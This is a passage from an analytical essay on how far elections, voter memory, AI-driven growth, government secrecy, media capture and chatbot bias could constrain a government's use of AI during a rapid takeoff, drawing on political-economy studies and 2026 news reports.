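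These results support both sanctioning and selection, but they rest on the assumption that voters want low taxes and low spending. They also show only that the prospect of an election can change a budget by a few per cent, which is weak evidence that it could stop a government from seizing a much larger prize.

A study from Brazil measured something closer to ordinary misconduct. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how towns spent federal money, choosing the towns by public lottery. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, read the reports for 496 towns and added up the money lost to fraud, diversion of funds and inflated bills. First-term mayors, who could run again, stole 27% less than second-term mayors, who could not run again immediately. The difference was about $55,000 for an average town, which received about $2 million in federal money.

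First-term and second-term mayors might differ in other ways, so Ferraz and Finan also looked at towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won or lost. They then compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and with first-term mayors who had equal political experience. The difference remained in each comparison.

They also found that the prospect of re-election reduced blatant theft, but the data suggest that it did not reduce violations that voters were unlikely to notice. During a takeoff, a government would have similarly little electoral reason to avoid using an AI system secretly. First-term and second-term mayors behaved much alike in towns that had local media or a public prosecutor. One explanation is that the risk of exposure or prosecution also restrained mayors who no longer needed votes. If so, courts and the press can partly replace the next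 election as a check on a leader's final term.

*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006), an earlier study, gives an idea of how much misconduct hurts politicians at the polls. It compared towns audited before a municipal election with towns audited after it, and found that a published audit reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more in towns with a radio station. If a mayor would otherwise have had a 40% chance, the loss is eight percentage points. Replacing the 30 points in the starting example with eight would mean that the election deterred a gain of only about 6. But the 20% is an average for all audited mayors, and the worst offenders probably lost more.

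The prospect of an election may restrain a government's AI policy even though few people choose a candidate over AI. List and Sturm found that electoral incentives strongly affected governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000, although the environment was also a secondary issue for most voters. A politician can win over a minority who care a lot about such an issue without losing many other voters. This works best when the minority knows what the government is doing, as people who oppose a data centre in their own town usually do.

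### Does policy follow opinion between elections?

If governments look ahead to the next election, policy should respond to public opinion even while the same politicians remain in office. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995) called this "rational anticipation" in *Dynamic Representation* and compared it with the more familiar route, in which voters replace politicians and the new ones pass different laws. They measured policy in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, and found that it followed changes in opinion and that the balance between the two routes differed by institution.

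Research on the states has found similar results. O'Connell, in *Dynamic Responsiveness in the American States, 1936 to 2014*, summarises a study in which changes in public opinion were associated with changes in state policy. Shifts in opinion may have mattered more than which party held power. The study found little consistent evidence that term limits or direct democracy made states more responsive.

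This is encouraging for electoral control during a takeoff, because a government that anticipates voters' reactions could change course as soon as it saw a poll, without waiting for an election. But both studies cover decades and broad questions of policy, such as how much the government should do. People had time to form views on these questions, and politicians had time to learn what those views were. During a takeoff, the government might have to decide within weeks whether to give a new system to the armed forces, and the public might not yet have an opinion for it to anticipate.

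Politicians can also know what the public thinks and do something else, as Trump did when he promised never to "stifle" AI. He may have judged that few people would change their vote over it, and he can't run again anyway.

### How far back voters look

Restraint also depends on whether voters will still hold a decision against the government when they vote. In *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, Lenz (2014) describes research with Andrew Healy which found that voters in US presidential elections judge the president's party largely on the economy in the election year and give earlier years much less weight. Because growth in any single year depends partly on luck, Lenz compares this to choosing a president by coin toss.

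An earlier article about the same research, YouGov's *Why recent economy matters*, narrows the period to the last six months before the vote. It attributes this to a psychological tendency to judge an experience by how it ended. In one well-known example, patients remembered a medical procedure by its most painful moment and its final moments rather than by their overall pain. Voters don't seem to want to judge presidents this way. Healy and Lenz found that people did consider the whole term when the information was presented in an easy-to-use form.

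Other researchers doubt that voters are so short-sighted. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance voters look across their entire record* (2016) describes a study of how the choice of starting date affects people's judgement of the economy. Employment figures in late 2012, for example, looked good compared with the previous month's but poor compared with those from 2008, before Barack Obama took office. The researchers concluded that voters take a president's full record into account.

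If Healy and Lenz are right, a government has an incentive to do unpopular things early. Suppose misconduct in the last year of a term would cut its chance of re-election by 30 points, but the same misconduct 18 months before the vote would cut it by only 10. The expected loss in the example would fall from 21 points to 7. The delay would weaken restraint both because politicians discount a distant vote and because voters partly forget what happened long before it.

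This research is about economic growth, however, and may not apply to a takeoff. Voters easily forget growth from two years ago because they can't tell much from their current income about when it rose. People who had lost their jobs to AI or come under new forms of surveillance would still be living with the results on election day, so they would only need to remember who was responsible. Forgetting is a bigger problem for decisions with no visible effects, such as who received access to a powerful system.

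### A president's final term

The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. The value of another term is therefore zero for a second-term president, which makes the left side of the condition zero. Any electoral restraint has to come from the president's concern for their party or chosen successor.

In December 2026 the next presidential election was 23 months away. With the other figures from the starting example, a party that valued the presidency at 100 would give up a gain of up to about 19 to protect its chances. A retiring president who stood to gain 15 personally would hold back only if a successor's victory was worth at least 80 to them, four-fifths of what another term of their own would have been worth. Some presidents would not care that much, but others might, especially if they expected an opponent to investigate them or undo their work.

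Parties have reasons to restrain a retiring leader. Barro suggested parties could promise later appointments to leaders who behave well in their last term. Ferejohn thought of the competitors in his model as parties that last indefinitely and must control their own office-holders. But few appointments would tempt a former president, and a party has limited power over a sitting one. Its members in Congress can refuse to pass bills or confirm nominees, and Republicans may be readier to do so after their losses in the 2026 midterms. They would find it harder to stop something the president could order without Congress.

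The evidence on governors also suggests that parties give only partial protection. Besley and Case found that the Democratic Party appeared to do worse in elections after a Democratic governor's final term. Voters seem to have held the party responsible, as the theory requires, but the prospect of that punishment was not enough to make the governors behave as if they were running again.

A would-be successor has stronger incentives to heed voters. A vice-president who hopes to run in 2028 needs votes and would share the blame for an unpopular decision. During a takeoff, the vice-president might argue inside the government for caution, or for quick and visible benefits before the election. The vice-president's influence would depend on the president's willingness to listen.

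Freedom from re-election can also do some good. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that term limits can help voters by making politicians more willing to act on their true preferences. Elections can distort judges' decisions, for example. Alt and colleagues cite research in which judges who faced competitive partisan elections gave harsher sentences than judges who faced only a vote on whether to keep them, mainly because their incentives differed. A president who thought that a pause in AI development was necessary but unpopular might find it easier to order one in a final term. Voters would then depend on having chosen a good president at an earlier election.

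### Between defeat and departure

An incumbent who has just lost has even less to fear from voters, because further misconduct cannot make the punishment worse. Alt and colleagues cite a study of Congress which found that, in sessions after the election, members who had lost their seats voted systematically differently from members who had kept theirs. Some studies of members who retired voluntarily found only that they voted less often, while others found that they voted more in line with their own views.

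A defeated US president keeps the powers of the office for about eleven weeks. In a takeoff that compressed three years of AI progress into four months, those weeks would bring nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace. The outgoing president could use them to approve a deployment, sign an agreement or give others access to a system. Some restraint would remain if the president hoped to run again, as Trump did after losing in 2020, or feared prosecution. The problem is much smaller in Britain, where handovers are faster.

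A government can reach the same position before the election if it is convinced it will lose whatever it does, as governments facing bad conditions are in Ferejohn's model. A governing party far behind in the polls a year before the vote might therefore feel little restraint for that whole year, which is longer than many of the takeoffs in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

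## Would AI-driven growth keep the government in office?

A government in office during a fast AI takeoff might also oversee the fastest economic growth in its country's history. If voters rewarded it for that, it could win the next election even after using AI in ways that most of them opposed. Suppose a boom gave the government a 95% chance of winning if it behaved and a 90% chance if it did not. The expected loss from misconduct in the condition for restraint would then fall from 21 to about 3.5.

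Before the vote, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* said Republicans would have "a genuine vindication story" if the AI boom produced visible growth and the Trump administration could credibly claim to have sped it up. Whether a takeoff would produce visible growth depends on who gains from it and how soon.

### What voters reward

Economic voting is the tendency to support the government when the economy does well and oppose it when the economy does badly. Voters respond mainly to recent changes they can feel, such as changes in their real income (income adjusted for inflation), the cost of living and the availability of jobs. Total output and share prices can rise a lot without improving any of these for most people.

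Suppose AI raises a country's output by 10% in a year, but most of the gain goes to people who own shares in AI companies. The table shows a country of five households.

| Household | Real income before | Real income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $40,000 | $39,200 | −2% |
| Second | $60,000 | $58,800 | −2% |
| Middle | $80,000 | $78,400 | −2% |
| Fourth | $100,000 | $98,000 | −2% |
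| Richest | $220,000 | $275,600 | +25% |
| Total | $500,000 | $550,000 | +10% |

The government could truthfully announce record growth, yet four households in five would be worse off.

Something similar happened in Britain between 1780 and 1840. Output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 14%, according to estimates collected in *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018). Working hours rose by 20%, so real pay per hour probably fell. Wages then grew quickly for the rest of the century, but few of the workers who had lost out could vote.

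AI could also raise real incomes by making things cheaper. Legal advice and private tuition might soon cost very little, but rent, food and electricity take up much more of a typical family's budget, and better software would do less to lower their prices. High prices badly hurt Republicans in the 2026 midterms, when about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

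Voters also have to decide whether the government deserves credit for the growth. Ebeid and Rodden (2006), in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, reasoned that people who judge a government's competence by the economy should do so only where its policies could plausibly matter and responsibility is fairly clear. A government that directed the leading AI project would have a stronger claim to credit for an AI boom than one that had left private companies alone, but it would also find it harder to escape blame for lost jobs.

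### Gains the government did not earn

In practice, voters sometimes reward politicians for good luck. Wolfers (2002) tested this in *Are Voters Rational?* using elections for US state governors. A rational voter should re-elect a governor who produces good results but ignore results the governor had nothing to do with. The oil price makes a good test because it strongly affects the economy of an oil-producing state, but a governor has almost no influence over it.

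Wolfers found that voters made some allowance for luck by comparing their state's economy with the national one. But voters in oil-producing states still tended to re-elect governors when the oil price rose and to vote them out when it fell. Similarly, voters in states whose economies swing more than the national economy tended to reward governors for national booms and punish them for recessions. A president who did nothing to cause an AI boom could therefore still benefit from it, and could lose office if it collapsed just before the election.

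The electoral benefit of a boom doesn't always go to the party in power. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that local windfalls from the US boom in oil and gas fracking raised the Republican vote and doubled the chance that a Republican would unseat a Democrat. Some voters apparently moved towards the party they associated with the industry, whoever was in office.

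A government can also receive a windfall directly, as it would if it owned shares in successful AI companies. The closest evidence comes from Brazil, where the federal government gives more money to towns with populations above certain thresholds. A town just above a threshold is much like one just below it but is entitled to a larger transfer. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) compared such towns, allowing for payments that did not match the rule. They measured corruption using the random audits that Ferraz and Finan also used.

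Brollo and colleagues found that a 10% increase in transfers had several effects:

- The share of towns with some form of corruption rose by 4.7 percentage points.
- The share with severe violations rose by 7.3 points.
- The share of the mayor's opponents who had a university degree fell by 2.7 points.
- The mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

Their explanation is that a larger budget makes theft harder for voters to detect. Voters judge the mayor's competence by the quality of public services, so a mayor who steals looks less competent. Stealing 10 from a budget of 100 cuts the money for services by 10%, but stealing 10 from a budget of 200 cuts it by only 5%, which voters can more easily blame on ordinary inefficiency. The mayor can therefore steal more before losing many votes. This attracts less able people into politics, and weaker opponents make it even easier for the mayor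 to win.

Voters seemed to punish exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds, which supports the central step of the argument. Voters could respond the same way to a national government with a large AI income. Such a government could provide better services than its predecessors while wasting or misusing much of the new money, and voters who compared their lives with four years earlier would see an improvement. But a president faces national media and well-funded opponents, which many Brazilian mayors do not, so the effect may differ in size for a national government.

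Windfalls can also make campaigns nastier. In *Resource Windfalls and Political Sabotage*, Lagziel, Lehrer and Raveh (2024) studied how money from natural resources affects campaigns, using more than five million television adverts from US governors' races. Their results support a model in which a windfall makes winning more valuable, so candidates put more effort into attacking each other. Control of AI profits would raise the value of winning much further.

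### Payments to voters from AI profits

A government with a stake in AI companies could also pay voters directly. Trump has said that such a stake would make Americans rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

The stake would have to be large, or the companies extremely profitable. The United States has about 135 million households. If the government owned 5% of a company that made $100 billion a year in profit, its share would be $5 billion, or about $37 per household. If it owned half of an industry that made $1 trillion a year in profit, its share would be $500 billion, or about $3,700 per household.

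In the five-household example, the middle household would need $1,600 to make up its loss. Paying that to every US household would cost $216 billion. US output is roughly $30 trillion, so 10% growth would add about $3 trillion. The payments would use about 7% of that increase. A government that could collect a small part of the gains from AI could therefore turn a small loss for most families into a gain.

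The government could also choose when to pay. Instead of sending each household $400 a year, it could save the money for four years and send a single payment of $1,600 one month before the election. If voters judge a government mainly by its last year, as Healy and Lenz found, the single payment would win more votes for the same money. A government that needed the money sooner could borrow against future profits or sell some of its shares.

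There is some evidence that prices already follow the electoral calendar. Giberson's *Gasoline Price Manipulation for Political Gains?* describes research on democratic countries which found that real petrol prices tended to fall more in the quarters before elections than in other quarters. This doesn't prove that governments caused the falls, but many can influence petrol prices through taxes.

A US president could not arrange the payments alone, because Congress has to authorise federal spending. From January 2027, a Democratic Congress could refuse to authorise them, or pass them and claim the credit. The opposition could also promise to pay the same amount. The governing party would then benefit only if voters doubted that promise or felt grateful for money they had already received. A law that fixed the date and formula for the payments well in advance would make it much harder to time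 them for an election.

Regular payments, even if a formula determined them, would also give every household an interest in AI profits. A party that wanted to pause development would then have to tell voters that their payments might shrink.

### When automation costs votes

Growth from AI could instead lead voters to remove the government if the gains don't reach most people. Research on industrial robots shows how this might happen.

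Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated how many robots per thousand workers each of 722 local labour markets had gained between 2011 and 2015, based on its mix of industries, and compared this with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016. Local economic trouble could have affected both, so they also ran the analysis with each area's mix of industries in 1980, long before the robots arrived. In their preferred estimate, each extra robot per thousand workers raised Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.3 percentage points.

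They also estimated that if robot use had grown 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. But her estimated margin in Pennsylvania is only 0.01% of the vote, and without that state Trump would still have won. The estimate also assumes that nothing else about the campaign would have changed. The evidence that robots moved votes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they decided the election. Because the Democrats held the White House at the time, the shift toward Trump may partly reflect anger at the government and partly his own appeal.

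Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, found a similar pattern in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to separate the effect of robots from local conditions. People more exposed to automation were less satisfied with the government and more likely to vote for the radical right. According to Bocconi University, the version published in 2021 found that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. That is a large difference, since only about 5% of the whole sample supported these parties.

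Mainstream left-wing parties, which usually promise to compensate people who lose out, gained nothing. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer believed such promises, partly because governments had little money to spend after the financial crisis. Trade unions, which had connected factory workers to these parties, had also grown weaker. An AI boom could give a government much more money and make its promises easier to believe. If it did not compensate the people who lost out, angry voters might still choose a party with no better plan for AI, so policy might not improve even if they punished the government by voting it out.

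So far, AI seems to have affected voting differently from robots. Antoniades and colleagues compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections across US counties, using job adverts to measure demand for AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in this demand, relative to the number of unemployed people, raised the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency in 2024, by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas, where moderates seem to have rewarded the party in power for a better local economy. It was about 2 points in Democratic strongholds, where much of it probably came from an increase in the number of highly educated workers, who tend to vote for Democrats.

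These are large effects for an increase of only about 0.1% in the share of job adverts that involved AI, and AI jobs may have gone to places that were already prospering. The Democrats lost the election, so local gains were not enough to save the governing party. Most importantly, the study covers a period when AI was creating local jobs. A takeoff in which AI replaced workers could have the opposite effect.

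The people most exposed to AI are also different, in that they tend to be office workers in large cities. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found in *The political geography of AI exposure* that 62 of the 100 most exposed US counties voted Democratic in 2024. If these workers lost their jobs under a Republican president, many would already have been voting against the government. But the closely contested states of Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed, so job losses there could still decide a presidential election.

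*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that people in AI-exposed occupations in Western Europe have tended to support the mainstream right and oppose redistribution, which is how people vote when they expect to gain. Their views could change if they came to expect losses. In the survey behind *What is Work For?* (2026), workers who thought AI would replace them supported redistribution more, but only in some of the groups, which the study defined by what people valued in a job.

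### A state that lives on AI income

All of this assumes the government still needs to please its citizens. Some writers argue that AI could weaken that need even if elections continued.

The argument starts with rentier states, where the government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its citizens. Oil often leads to this because its revenue is unusually easy to tax, and because the industry needs so much investment at the start that the state often ends up owning much of it (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). AI shares some of these features, since a few companies receive much of the income and need very expensive data centres.

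Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this to a future in which AI can do nearly all human work. They describe several steps:

1. Companies and governments automate jobs, beginning with junior staff and working upwards.
2. AI overtakes even the most talented people, so ordinary people can no longer rise through their work.
3. Capital, natural resources and control over AI become far more valuable than labour.
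4. Governments and companies no longer profit from investing in people, for example by educating them, and have less reason to look after them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) adds that states depend on people for much more than taxes. They need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and officials to carry out decisions. They also need most people to obey the law without being forced to. This dependence helped persuade governments to educate their populations and give them political rights. If AI took over these roles, a country could still hold elections, but its government would lose less by ignoring voters.

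Payments to citizens might not solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people living on state payments would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI use early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Both works favour taxing AI income, but a government funded entirely this way would come closer to being a rentier state. Legal rights to the money, which a government could not easily withdraw, would reduce this danger.

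One objection is that voters with nothing to offer as workers or taxpayers could still remove the government. A politician who wants to win needs votes, whatever pays for the budget. In an interview recorded in December 2025, the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Rose Hadshar why people would give up political rights they had fought so hard to win. Hadshar did not expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagined elections in which small groups chose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and the candidates competed to pay voters the most. Voters might be content with the money while a few powerful people decided foreign policy and the direction of AI.

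In that case elections would still constrain governments' decisions about payments, but little else. This outcome would depend on whether independent candidates could still reach voters, which the theory of rentier states doesn't settle.

The comparison with oil states is also weaker for established democracies. Many oil states had weak institutions before they became rich. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The Brazilian evidence is more relevant because the mayors faced real elections. It supports a milder version of the argument, in which money from outside makes politicians more corrupt and harder to remove but does not make elections meaningless.

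A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a stable period in which a few owners live off AI while everyone else is unemployed might never arrive, because AI that could do every job could also help make weapons, and companies would keep trying to build more capable systems. That would not help voters, but it suggests that other dangers could come first.

### Could this happen within months?

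Drago and Laine say that people could lose their power gradually or suddenly. A state's finances would probably change too slowly for people to lose it during a takeoff of a few months. Taxes on personal income and wages provide about four-fifths of US federal revenue. If AI suddenly put millions of people out of work, the government would lose some of this money and have to pay more in benefits, perhaps before it had worked out how to tax the new AI profits. It might then need its remaining taxpayers more for a time.

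A software intelligence explosion would also leave a lot of work for people. Better software doesn't immediately produce robots to repair power lines or care for patients, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of AI workers. The government would still need most of its staff, though it could replace some of them long before it could automate the whole economy.

Share prices can rise within days, and companies can announce job cuts within weeks. Lower prices and new jobs usually take longer, because firms have to reorganise first. An election soon after a takeoff might therefore come when many people had seen the losses but few had seen the gains. That would hurt the government unless it could send out payments in time, which it could fund by borrowing before the profits arrived.

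## Could the government control what voters know and believe?

Voters can only punish a government for things they know about. A government that directed the leading AI project could hide its decisions, put pressure on the news media, or use AI to change people's minds directly. Any of these would reduce the number of votes it lost through misconduct, which would shrink the difference between p1 and p0 in the condition for restraint.

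Suppose some misconduct would reduce the government's chance of re-election by 30 percentage points if voters knew about it. If there were only a one-in-three chance that voters would find out before the election, the average reduction would be only 10 points.

### The Manhattan Project and the 1944 election

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, was more than two years old when Americans voted in November 1944. Voters knew nothing about it when they re-elected Franklin Roosevelt as president and made Harry Truman vice-president. Truman learned the project's purpose only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, when he became president and had to decide whether to use the bomb. Within four months, American aircraft had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

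Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, though few of its members knew what it was. At first, officials used money that Congress had approved for other purposes, including funds for the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they feared that Germany was ahead, and they wanted money specifically for the bomb. War Secretary Henry Stimson and the scientist Vannevar Bush met the leaders of the House, with General George Marshall there to impress them. Stimson also briefed a few senators. One senator got a call an hour before the meeting telling him not to let even his staff know where he was going.

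Officials asked congressional leaders to hide the money for the Manhattan Project and discourage questions. Congress then voted $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew what it was for, the reporter Catie Edmondson says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She searched the records of the floor debates and found no real discussion of the money. The leaders told other members that the spending was part of the war effort and not to be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

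By February 1945, the Manhattan Project was becoming hard to keep secret, as the under-secretary of war, Robert Patterson, explained in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). About 120,000 people worked at the project's sites, and members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Patterson had told a House subcommittee in a closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer several other questions. The War Department had also refused to let a committee led by then-Senator Truman visit the site at Pasco, Washington.

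Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who hunted for waste in military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him rough costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Roosevelt eventually let Engel and a few colleagues visit the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but the visit took place months after the election.

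A democratic government can therefore keep a huge project secret from voters through a national election. The secrecy probably did not change the election result, since many Americans would have supported building the bomb during a world war. The war also made the secret easier to keep. When one of the congressmen who knew told a reporter about the bomb, Speaker Sam Rayburn appealed to the reporter's patriotism, and the story never appeared.

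Peacetime would make an AI project harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, but other differences would make it easier. A software intelligence explosion could happen in existing data centres, whereas the Manhattan Project needed new factories and a large workforce, which made members of Congress suspicious. If AI did most of the research, only a few people would need to know about it. The secret would also need to last only months, compared with about three years for the atomic bomb.

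### What companies and the government already keep private

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees wanted to stop releasing the most capable models and use them only inside the companies. If that happened, voters would judge AI by the older models they could use themselves, and might think a takeoff was years away when it had already begun.

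The gap between internal and public models is not new. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart of Anthropic's models to calculate that the company's gap averaged about five points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026, which covers most of the midterm campaign. Such points are hard to translate into everyday terms.

Outside experts can tell the public something about these models. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a lot of private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared two days after the midterms. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help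 other AI developers move faster.

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. These numbers are very close, but only readers of the private version could see how uncertain the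 company was.

The government has kept AI secrets too. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, which protects online messages and payments. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

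The National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further research to a small team that worked closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The newspaper published the story on 3 December and dated the request to the preceding weeks, so the NSA may have made it after the midterms on 3 November. But the private talks had begun in the summer, and voters did not know about them when they voted.

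On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement did not mention a pause. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

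This secrecy was reasonable because the details could have helped criminals or hostile governments. Most voters would probably want their government to keep such a secret. But the same private arrangement could hide decisions that were merely embarrassing, and voters could not tell the difference.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Trump had publicly promised never to "stifle" AI. Knowing about the rejections might have improved voters' opinion of his government if they wanted stricter controls and worsened it if they wanted faster progress. Secrecy can therefore make it hard for voters to choose the right leaders even when the government is doing something many of them would like.

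Still, the encryption secret came out about a month after the election. Private companies struggle to keep secrets because their employees talk to journalists and their researchers want credit for discoveries. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, revealed how capable one of its unreleased models was. The government could keep secrets more easily if it classified the leading AI project, since employees who talked could then go to prison.

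Companies could also narrow the gap by releasing their models sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Voters would learn much more about what AI could do, but more people would also have access to dangerous abilities.

### The price of silence

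A government can't keep a secret if journalists discover and publish it. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat studied how a government might stop journalists from publishing, which they call media capture. The government offers each news outlet a benefit, such as money, a public contract or a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses, in return for suppressing a damaging story.

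In their model, some of the audience wants real news, and the outlets that publish the story share the income from this audience. If every other outlet stays silent, one that breaks the story gets all of that income. The government therefore has to pay each outlet as much as it could earn from an exclusive. It can afford to silence them all only if

n × a × t ≤ r

- n is the number of independent outlets.
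- a is the income an outlet would earn if it alone published the story.
- t is what it costs the government to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit.
- r is the value to the government of keeping the story quiet.

If an exclusive is worth $10 million, t is 1 and the government values silence at $100 million, it can silence three outlets for $30 million. Silencing twelve would cost $120 million, so it would not try. If all twelve published the story, each would earn less than $1 million from it, yet the government would have to offer each of them $10 million, because any outlet that published alone would have an exclusive. Competition protects voters by raising the total price of silence. Outlets with the same owner count as one, because the owner can make a single deal for all of them.

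A takeoff could make the media's silence worth far more to the government. If that silence were worth $1 billion, the government could afford to buy it from up to 100 outlets. Silence might also become cheaper to buy, because a government that controlled access to the strongest AI could offer that access to media owners at little cost to itself.

In Peru in the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. He kept receipts and contracts and filmed many of the meetings. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) and found that Montesinos paid television owners about 100 times as much as he paid judges and politicians. The bribe for one channel was five times the total for all the opposition politicians.

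McMillan and Zoido concluded that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos would not have paid so much to remove a weak one. But television owners may have received more than judges partly because they had more bargaining power. They were already rich and could hold out for more, while Montesinos could replace one corruptible judge with another.

Montesinos had not bought Canal N, a cable channel with few subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing an opposition congressman to change sides. Larger channels then showed it too, and Fujimori's presidency ended within about ten weeks. One independent outlet was enough to expose the bribery, but the video aired a few months after Fujimori had won another term. In a short takeoff, a similar delay could make the news useless to voters.

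### When chatbots become a source of news

If people got most of their news from a few AI chatbots, a government would have fewer companies to silence. That had not happened by 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. Other surveys, using different questions, put the figure as high as 40%. Many more people see AI summaries in search results.

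Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of an election. Bode and Groome describe research that found chatbots answered most questions about how and where to vote accurately 92 to 95% of the time, but were less accurate in Spanish. Chatbots may matter more in local races that newspapers hardly cover. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used them in such races, including a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Companies don't disclose how they train these models or how the models choose their sources, so he could not easily have checked for bias.

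The government might also be able to buy a chatbot's silence for less than a newspaper's. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites company figures showing that elections and voting came up in only about 0.51% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026. Few people would switch chatbots because one had a political exclusive, so *a* in Besley and Prat's model would be small. The government also has more to offer an AI company than a newspaper, from defence contracts to permission to release a model.

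On the other hand, chatbots mostly repeat what journalists have already published, so a government that controlled every chatbot would still have to deal with newspapers and television. If users caught a company hiding news, the company could also lose the trust of people who rely on its chatbot for work or advice.

Chatbots also differ from newspapers in that each reader can get a different answer. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, studied this in the last four days of the midterm campaign. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, who asked questions about candidates, the administration, local news and how to vote. Each person asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every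 answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Some answers changed much more. One Michigan Democrat received an answer that the judges considered neutral when ChatGPT could not use its memory, but one that endorsed the Democrat in the race and scored −3 when it could. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. These results are preliminary and come from a small sample.

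The slant doesn't help whichever party is in office, since it pushed Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. If anything, it would make voters harder for the government to win over. But the study shows how a deliberate bias could be hard to detect. If a chatbot gave one message to government supporters and another to undecided voters, auditors who used a new account would see neither. They would have to look at answers in real users' accounts, as the Princeton researchers did.

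### How well AI persuades people

AI can change people's political opinions in a single conversation. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with more than 2,300 participants in the US. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than a typical campaign advert has. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around ten points.

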